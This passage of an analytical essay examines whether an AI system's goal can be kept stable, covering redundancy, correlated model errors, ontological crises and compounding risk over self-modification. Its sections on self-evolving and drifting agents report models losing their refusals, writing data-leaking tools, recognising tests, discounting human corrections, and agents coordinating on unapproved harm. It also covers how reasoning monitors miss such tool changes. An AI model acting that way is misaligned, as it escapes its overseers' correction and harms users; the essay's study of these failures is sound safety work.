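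The backup unit shut down first. The active unit failed for the same reason within a tenth of a second and sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss partly to a habit of designing only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if the error means that the unit is broken and the other one works. Here both units were in working order, and any additional identical units would also have shut down.

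### Shared causes for a goal specification

The simplest shared cause of failure is a mistake someone makes before the copying starts. If a clerk types 11:00 when the pharmacies need their orders by 10:00, all seven copies will contain the same wrong time, so comparing hashes or taking a vote won't reveal the error.

A faulty update can later introduce the same error into every copy. The repair routine treats any change that reaches three or fewer of the seven copies as damage and reverses it. For legitimate changes to last, something must therefore be able to write to at least four copies at once, and it can also spread an error to them. Sending updates out in stages helps only if somebody notices the error before the last stage.

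The copies can also all be correct while the program that reads them misinterprets them. The planner that rounded lateness down to whole hours would have misread any of the seven files in the same way. Running seven installations of that planner wouldn't help, because all seven would make the same mistake, which is roughly what happened on Ariane 5.

Deliberate alteration is different because an attacker doesn't strike at random. According to Forethought, wiping out every copy of a widely stored specification would take either a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action. Changing the specification takes less. If an attacker alters four of seven copies in the same way between two votes, the repair routine will overwrite the other three. The risk therefore depends on how many separate break-ins the attacker needs to alter four copies, and one is enough if a single administrator's password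 controls all seven.

Redundancy works against the designer once a wrong change has gone through. If the acceptance rule lets through a rewrite that moves the deadline to 19:00, the program writes it to every copy and calculates new hashes, and the same safeguards then protect 19:00. Separate flips are as unlikely to corrupt the new text as the old. If a forgotten backup that still holds 11:00 comes back into service, the other six copies will outvote it at the next vote, and it will be changed to 19:00. An archive that the repair routine can't write to would keep the original wording, but that would only help if someone had a reason to check it.

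### Language models that make the same mistakes

Voting can also apply to judgments. Forethought suggests that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could independently decide what a goal requires, and the majority would prevail. This is meant to correct drift that is "effectively random". Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the errors of today's language models are far from random in that sense.

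If two models both get a four-option question wrong and pick their wrong answers at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of such questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, since all models are prone to certain wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that continues, choosing more accurate models for a vote will also mean choosing less independent ones.

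*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the standard formula is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their φ was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes, and a thousand models with the same φ would be worth about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but "wrong" means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so some of those items are probably just debatable.

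Results on other tasks are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

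A vote is bound to fail when every member is wrong, and the average correlation between members can understate how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. In its data, 5.2% of the mathematics problems were missed by every one of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to be wrong.

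Mixing models from different families reduces shared failures less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, this rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). A partner with less correlated errors may therefore not help if it is also less accurate. The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

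Researchers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, this test can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

Similar doubts apply to using many AI systems to restrain one that goes wrong. *"Redundant" AI alignment* (quevivasbien) models many instances of one AI that can jointly shut down any instance that gets out of control. With 200 instances, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 1% or less while their capabilities are still similar. But the model assumes that each instance's capability is independent of the others', and quevivasbien leaves open what happens if that is wrong or if errant instances help one another. *Inferred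 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) discusses the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

### What diversity still buys

Diversity is still useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a 17-fold improvement, though the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee proved that if no input causes more than half of all programmers' programs to fail, a vote does at least as well, on average, as a single program.

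Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without that program, the average single program failed on about 173 inputs per million.

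Diversity helps more when someone chooses it deliberately. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods. Their formula replaces the earlier variance with the covariance between how hard an input is for one method and how hard it is for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. For language models, the gains so far are smaller. Tieman and Markou measured how differently models construct their answers to unrelated prompts, and picked the groups of five that differed most. Majority votes in these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than in equally capable groups.

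The wholesaler could therefore reduce the risk of misreading by running three planners built in different ways, but all three would still read the same file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models, however large, still judges against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two specifications were written independently in a formal language and compared mathematically before the next stage of development began. This comparison could catch a clerk's typing error, but not a wrong deadline that the wholesaler had given to both writers.

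## Detecting changed behaviour when the specification is intact

Suppose that every night the wholesaler's planner compares the day's routes with the day's complaints and adjusts the numbers it uses to rank routes. One pharmacy never complains, even when its order arrives at noon, so the planner gives it less and less weight. After a few months, its orders are late every day. The disk has made no errors, all seven copies of the file still give the deadline as 11:00, and the processor has carried out every adjustment correctly.

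Forethought concedes that error correction doesn't rule out this kind of drift. The planner's learned numbers ought to change as it learns, so there is no correct version to restore.

The wholesaler can at least compare the deliveries with a goal file. Forethought thinks designers may be able to keep an AI system's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit formula, so that learning new facts wouldn't change the goals. But humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and AI systems may turn out the same way. A neural network trained to deliver medicine on time might hold its goal in the same weights as its knowledge of traffic. A hash of those weights would then change whenever the network learned about roadworks, whether or not its goal had changed.

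### When the goal's concepts no longer fit

A goal can also become ambiguous even though the system keeps its goal file and reads it correctly. Suppose the first planner counts an order as delivered when the van stops at the address. A later planner treats the van's arrival, the unloading and the pharmacist's signature as separate events. "Deliver by 11:00" could then refer to any of the three, and the file doesn't specify which.

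The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, a goal defined in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones. For example, an agent whose model uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it needs another way to tell whether it is succeeding.

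In De Blanc's much smaller worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, numbered here from left to right. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so place 4 has a value of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. If it keeps the old table of values, it will stop at place 4, one step short of the end.

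De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the two models. A function φ turns each new place into a probability distribution over the old places, and a second function translates back. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations. A computer search picks the pair of functions that minimises the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places it translates into.

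The values below come from the best result of ten searches. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing at old place 3.

| New place | Translates into old place | Value if the goal was old place 4 | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

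This is clearly the right answer for the original goal, but the other goal is harder. The translation sends the agent to new place 4, because that is one step from the right end, as old place 3 was. But if the designer chose old place 3 because it was two steps from the door on the left, the agent should go to new place 3. We can't tell from the structure of the two models which reason the designer had in mind. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

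A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and any signal is only a proxy for it. If the delivery program's goal were to collect "delivered" messages from the drivers' scanners, a faulty scanner that sent them all day would satisfy it.

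### Can the original program judge its successors?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Forethought study, once argued that self-replicating space probes could carry instructions to spread first and produce welfare later. The instructions might need only a billionth of a probe's storage, and error-correcting codes would make them very unlikely to mutate. Remmelt Ellen objected that this can't work for an AI system that learns new code for turning inputs into outputs, because its interactions with the environment introduce errors that nothing can detect and correct.

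Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the role of the codes. The codes keep the same programs available for eons, and those programs can evaluate later changes. Shulman agreed that the codes don't cover every change that learning could produce, though there might be other reasons why such changes would preserve good or terrible properties.

Ellen still thought this unsound, for three reasons. First, a probe adaptable enough to found new civilisations can't also check its new code against the original copies. Second, a large store of preloaded knowledge differs in kind from a system that adapts. Third, designs that mutate freely will use resources and multiply better than rigid ones, so a single group that launches a mutable design could defeat everyone else's precautions.

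Ellen is right that comparing bits is useless here, since a new planner should differ from the old one. But Shulman suggested using the old program to check the new one, and the two needn't be similar for that. The wholesaler could let the planner change but keep the original scoring routine, and run it on every route a new planner proposes. That routine would have marked an arrival at 11:59 as late, which would have exposed the rounding error.

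A preserved scorer's main limitation is the knowledge it lacks. This one doesn't account for time zones, so it would approve late deliveries to the pharmacies in the east. Shulman allowed for originals that do some learning, but a scorer that has learned about time zones is also a changed program, and someone has to check what else it learned. Forethought suggests starting several reset copies, informing them in different ways and having them discuss the decision. If they disagree, the way they were informed probably affected their answers. Agreement is weaker evidence, since copies of one design can share a mistake.

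Ellen's correspondent, Forrest, added that a short instruction may have too little influence over the huge optimised system around it. This is a fair warning to designers, since preserving a judge achieves nothing unless changes need its approval. The argument about competition depends on how much free mutation helps, and Ellen asks in passing whether it helps at all. Paul Christiano, whom Ellen quotes, thinks that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. The exchange therefore supports the claim that error correction isn't enough by itself, which Shulman had already granted, but it doesn't establish Ellen's much broader conclusion that no combination of error-correcting methods can keep advanced AI safe in the long term.

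### Agents that learn from harmless work

Researchers can now measure this kind of drift in language-model agents, which use tools and act over many steps. Many of these agents improve without changing their weights, by writing notes on finished tasks and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% beforehand to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

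The same researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent has a record of past actions and the feedback they earned. Several leading models, including GPT-5, chose what had worked before over what the user needed in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The wholesaler's planner made the same mistake with the pharmacy that never complained. Both systems had learned to follow a signal that usually accompanies the goal, and they followed it in a case where it didn't.

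Notes also make prompts longer, which might by itself make a model less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. On one set of browser tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with GPT-4o rose from 37% without notes to 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, the share was 38%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the notes seems to account for nearly all of the change.

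The likely reason is that notes on harmless work describe how to get things done and rarely cover when to refuse. Retrieving more of these notes made safety worse, and none of the seven models tested returned to its starting level. Notes about refusals helped, but they also made the agents refuse harmless requests. A refusal rate doesn't directly measure a goal, but the developers wanted these refusals and nobody decided to weaken them.

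*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that couldn't modify itself. The self-modifying agents worked as personal assistants and could rewrite either their operating instructions, their memory procedures or their tools. They did a series of ordinary tasks, then stopped modifying themselves and took safety tests alongside their unmodified copies. The modified agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. They also had safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies had none.

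That zero is misleading, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unmodified copy would pass and the modified agent would fail. The results for all the candidate tests they tried are a better guide. The modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435, or 32%, and the copies failed 833, or 24%. Even this gap may be larger than on ordinary tasks, since the candidates came from the same search. In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, although removing them had previously been the default. That change may be sensible for the task at hand, but it is dangerous in every later task that uses the tool.

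### Drift during one long task

An agent can also drift within a single task, as its history grows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards an opposing goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget the agent put into stocks that suited the assigned goal without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

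With instructions that simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when that goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other one, removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though in the hardest condition it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. Most models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. An agent that is supposed to abandon an old policy may therefore seem to have done so, judging by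 its new decisions, while leaving the results of its old ones in place.

Arike and colleagues also investigated what caused the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's own past responses with random strings produced more drift, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

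*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B do much better on the original test, with essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued the drift or failed to correct it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered well. A successor that inherits its predecessor's records is in a similar position to these models, and may inherit the drift even if it would never have drifted by itself.

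Values a model learned in training can also override its written instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through 12 tasks under a written rule, with arguments against the rule placed in code comments. One rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and by the ninth task was breaking it in every run. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Many people would prefer the agent's choice to the rule, but an operator relying on the rule would have found it unchanged in its file throughout.

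The remedy depends on how the agent lost its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later prompts, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the model no longer connects it with the right object. Repeating the goal in every prompt should fix commitment drift but not binding drift. For example, reminding a delivery agent of the 11:00 deadline won't help if it has mixed up two pharmacies.

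### Restoring the instructions

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions repairs its behaviour when the agent keeps the memory it built up under edited ones. The original instructions told GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited ones told it to be brief and decisive. Under the edited instructions, the agent accumulated memories of users rewarding speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions, left the memory in place and gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to deploy an urgent software fix.

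Another model scored the responses for decisiveness. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited one 7.0, and the agent after the restoration 5.4, so 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). Anyone who inspected only the instructions would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

The figure shows that memory can outweigh instructions, but not that the edit caused the remaining change in behaviour. The users recorded in the memory really had rewarded speed, and an agent that had served them under its original instructions might have become just as decisive. Tallam didn't test such an agent, and used only one model and very few tasks.

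A follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks with three random seeds. Instead of using a judge, Tallam measured numerically how far each response's meaning was from the original agent's. By this measure, 0.78 of the change remained for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude. These figures are weaker evidence than the 0.68, because the memory was now a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. After the restoration, the agent received the same input as if nobody had ever edited its instructions. The result shows that 50 unrelated notes can change a model's responses a good deal. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate lasting effects of memory from the effects of any change in context, and plans a larger study that includes filler text of matching length.

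Menon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that correct instructions may not be enough to make a model pursue the stated goal. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make emissions the goal but left its history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

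### What each check can miss

A designer who keeps a working copy of the original system can give both versions the same tasks and look for differences. This finds changes that nobody thought to test for, but it can't find faults that the two versions share. In Das and colleagues' experiment, both agents failed 591 of the candidate tests, and a comparison alone would have flagged none of them. Some differences are also not faults, as when the modified agents passed 242 tests that their copies failed. Someone has to decide which changes are improvements, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no accepted criterion for telling legitimate adaptation from goal drift. The same agent can also behave differently on two attempts at the same task, so a difference between a single pair of runs is weak evidence of a change.

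Fixed test cases with known answers avoid the problem of judging differences. A van that arrives at 11:59 should always count as late, and one such case would have stopped the faulty planner. But a fixed set covers only the situations its author thought of, and it goes out of date when the world changes. A set written before the wholesaler expanded eastwards would contain no cases involving time zones. Average scores can also hide rare disasters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a long simulation of a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. Finding such runs takes many repetitions, and more are needed when the tolerable risk is lower. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Menon and colleagues saw signs of such recognition in some of their transcripts.

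Restoring part of a system and measuring how much of the changed behaviour remains can show where the change is stored. If restoring the instructions has little effect but clearing the memory brings the old behaviour back, the memory is probably responsible. The test needs a comparison with neutral text of the same length, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. It will also miss any part the designer forgot to restore, such as a tool the agent wrote for itself. Restoring everything brings back the original behaviour, apart from chance variation, but also discards everything useful the system learned. Forethought suggests frequent resets for tasks that don't need long experience, and supervision by less experienced systems for tasks that do. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block catastrophic ones.

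Designers can also monitor an agent's written reasoning. Das and colleagues built such a monitor, which caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90% of harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can look harmless even when the tool's code leaks private data.

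These checks concern what a system does now, and it may pass them while becoming harder to correct later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually modifies itself to give the corrections less weight. Its performance keeps improving, so ordinary tests show nothing wrong. They propose periodically giving the system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much they change it. For the delivery program, the wholesaler could enter ten complaints on behalf of the silent pharmacy and see whether the pharmacy's orders start to arrive earlier. If they don't, the planner has probably stopped learning from complaints, even if every other delivery that week is on time.

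## Adding up the risk over many modifications

A planner that passes all of these checks today may adopt thousands of rewrites over the following years, and each one could make it lose the goal. In an exchange with the AI researcher Mark Waser, Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying system that doesn't prove its changes correct will fail at some point over a billion changes. He reasoned that each unproved change has a conditionally independent chance of failure, so the next change is as likely to fail as the first one was, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

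### A constant risk per change

If each change fails with probability *p*, a system survives the first change with probability 1 − *p*, the first two with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is very close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ.

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of surviving a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 37% |
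| 10⁻¹⁰ | 90% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 99% |

The arithmetic is right, and risks that sound negligible can add up to a large one over a billion rewrites. At one rewrite a night, the delivery program would take 2.7 million years to make that many, though a system that rewrote itself a thousand times a second would take only twelve days. Many rewrites also have nothing to do with the goal. If only a thousand of the billion could damage it, a risk of 10⁻⁶ for each of those would add up to just 0.1%. But it is hard to tell which thousand those are, since the rewrite that made the planner round down lateness looked like a simple gain in speed.

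### Risks that shrink

Independence matters less to this argument than it seems. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that change *k* fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of surviving *n* changes is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), whether or not the failures are independent. This product is at least 1 minus the sum of the risks, and at most *e* to the power of minus that sum. The system therefore probably survives forever if the risks add up to a small total, and eventually fails if their sum grows without limit.

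Suppose the risk at step *k* is 0.01/*k*². The first change has a 1% chance of failing, the second 0.25%, and the tenth 0.01%. Over an endless series of changes, these risks add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.6%, so the system has a 98.4% chance of never failing. If the risk falls only as 0.01/*k*, the sum grows without bound and the system is certain to fail eventually. Even then, it has an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes, and that chance falls to 50% only after about 10³⁰ changes.

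A nonzero risk at every change therefore doesn't mean that the system will fail. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that the risk doesn't fall too quickly. That premise is plausible for a system that checks every change in the same way, and a rapidly falling risk would need some explanation. On the 0.01/*k*² schedule, the risk can be at most 10⁻¹⁴ at the millionth change and 10⁻²⁰ at the billionth. A system might become a better judge of its own changes as it improves, but an imperfect one might become a worse judge, and the risk would then rise.

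### Failures that cluster and failures that can be undone

Shared causes of failure make redundancy less effective, but they make a goal more likely to survive a long sequence of changes. If 1% of designs have a flaw that ruins the goal at the first rewrite, and the other 99% never fail, the first rewrite carries a 1% risk, but the chance of surviving a billion rewrites is still 99%. In general, if each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, the chance that none does could be anywhere between zero and 99.9999999%, depending on how the failures cluster.

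This is also the strongest argument for proof. A single proof can cover every change the system will ever accept, so the chance that the proof fails is counted once, not once per change. If there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false, that adds at most 1 percentage point to the total risk, whether the system accepts ten changes or a billion.

The compounding argument is also weaker when the system or its owner can reverse errors. Suppose one change in a million damages the goal, and each later step has a 1% chance of repairing the damage. The system then spends about 0.01% of its time pursuing the wrong goal, however long it runs, which might be tolerable for a medicine wholesaler. But the argument still holds for errors that nobody can undo. If one error in a thousand also disables the repair, permanent failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per change, and the chance of avoiding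 them over a billion changes is again 37%.

Greater care doesn't help much if each modification still carries the same risk as the one before. Cutting that risk a hundredfold only makes the system last a hundred times longer on average, and extra copies of the specification don't reduce it at all.

### What testing can show

Suppose a designer tests *N* modifications and none of them damages the goal. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/*N*. Showing that *p* is at most 10⁻⁹ takes three billion trials without a failure, and at a rate of 10⁻⁹ the goal still has only a 37% chance of surviving a billion modifications. Showing that this chance is at least 99% would take 300 billion trials without a failure, or 300 for each modification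 the system will make.

Aircraft engineers have also faced this problem. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one such computer would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 at once would still take 114 years.

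They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as people remove its bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs they examined, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

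Testing can be much faster when the system under test acts rarely. For the same target, Butler and Finelli calculated that software that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it in a test, would take only about 1.3 years to test. At a tenth of a second per trial, 10,000 computers could run three billion trials in about eight hours, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Their doubts now concern the test equipment and the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. If that procedure doesn't account for time zones, three billion clean trials can't show whether the system handles the pharmacies in the east correctly.

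*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) raises two problems that are worse for a system that rewrites itself. The first is that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. Nobody can draw a representative sample of a self-modifying system's later proposals, because they will come from successors that don't exist yet. The second is that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in a repaired program has to come from running it for a long time without a failure. A program that rewrites itself every night never runs unchanged for more than a day.

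Past success is evidence that future failure is less likely. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. If the same formula applies to modifications, a system that has survived a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a billion. That chance is still very poor, but it is much higher than the 10⁻⁴³⁴ for a known constant risk of one in a million per modification, because a long clean record is evidence that the risk is lower than that.

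A more confident prediction must rest on something besides the record. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who wants a median life of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before testing. Official requirements have nevertheless become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, and the limit for a later British design was once in a billion. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should make of expensive analyses that "are so often wrong".

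### Dividing a fixed error budget

A designer can make the risk fall by demanding stronger evidence for each successive change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an acceptance rule. The original Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The statistical version accepts experimental evidence instead.

The designer chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%. The *k*th test may then wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite series adds up to δ. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% over the system's whole life. Each test must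 be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests needn't be independent. Wu and colleagues state that a nonzero error rate per attempt doesn't imply eventual failure.

The number of observations needed for this stronger evidence grows only logarithmically as the required error rate falls. Suppose a change raises a score between 0 and 1 by 0.01, and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 240,000 paired comparisons of the old and new versions are enough at the first test, and about 1.3 million at the billionth.

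The tiny error rates that seem to avoid the need for three billion trials come from the theory of random sampling, and nobody has observed them. The budget limits only the harm from unlucky samples. At the billionth test, the permitted error rate is 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and other sources of error, such as a silent processor fault or a candidate that has somehow seen the test data, are far more likely than that.

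Wu and colleagues' guarantee also protects only the score that the designer chose. They note that it doesn't bound rare catastrophic losses, and that it fails if a change can rewrite the evaluator. A planner that improves average punctuality by a minute but sends everyone the wrong medicine once a year could pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a 2026 paper on formal limits, shows that a system's measured score can rise with every accepted update while its true score falls.

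The experiments so far are small. In one, Wu and colleagues ran a program 2,000 times, and in each run it chose settings for 36 numerical tasks over 40 rounds. When the program adopted whatever looked better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, no run did, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% chance of error at every test also had no failures, used fewer comparisons than the budget and ended with a slightly higher score. In simulations with weaker effects, the budget cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were changes that had no effect, and the budgeted systems ended with lower scores because they also rejected useful changes. The budget is meant to limit errors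 over a very long sequence of changes, and forty rounds are too few to test that.

Keeping the total risk finite may also prevent a system from improving indefinitely. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that classifies each change as safe or unsafe from some measurements, when safe and unsafe changes overlap on those measurements. Lowering the chance of accepting an unsafe change then also lowers the chance of accepting a safe one. Scrivens proves that if the risk at each step falls as a power of the step number, fast enough for its sum to be finite, then the expected number of accepted improvements is also finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

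The effect is large even over a finite number of steps. Suppose safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the gate's measure, and the designer allows one expected bad acceptance in a million steps. The gate can accept at most about 87 improvements, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that checks proofs. The result for infinitely many steps does not apply to some slowly falling risk schedules, but they face a similar ceiling over any finite run.

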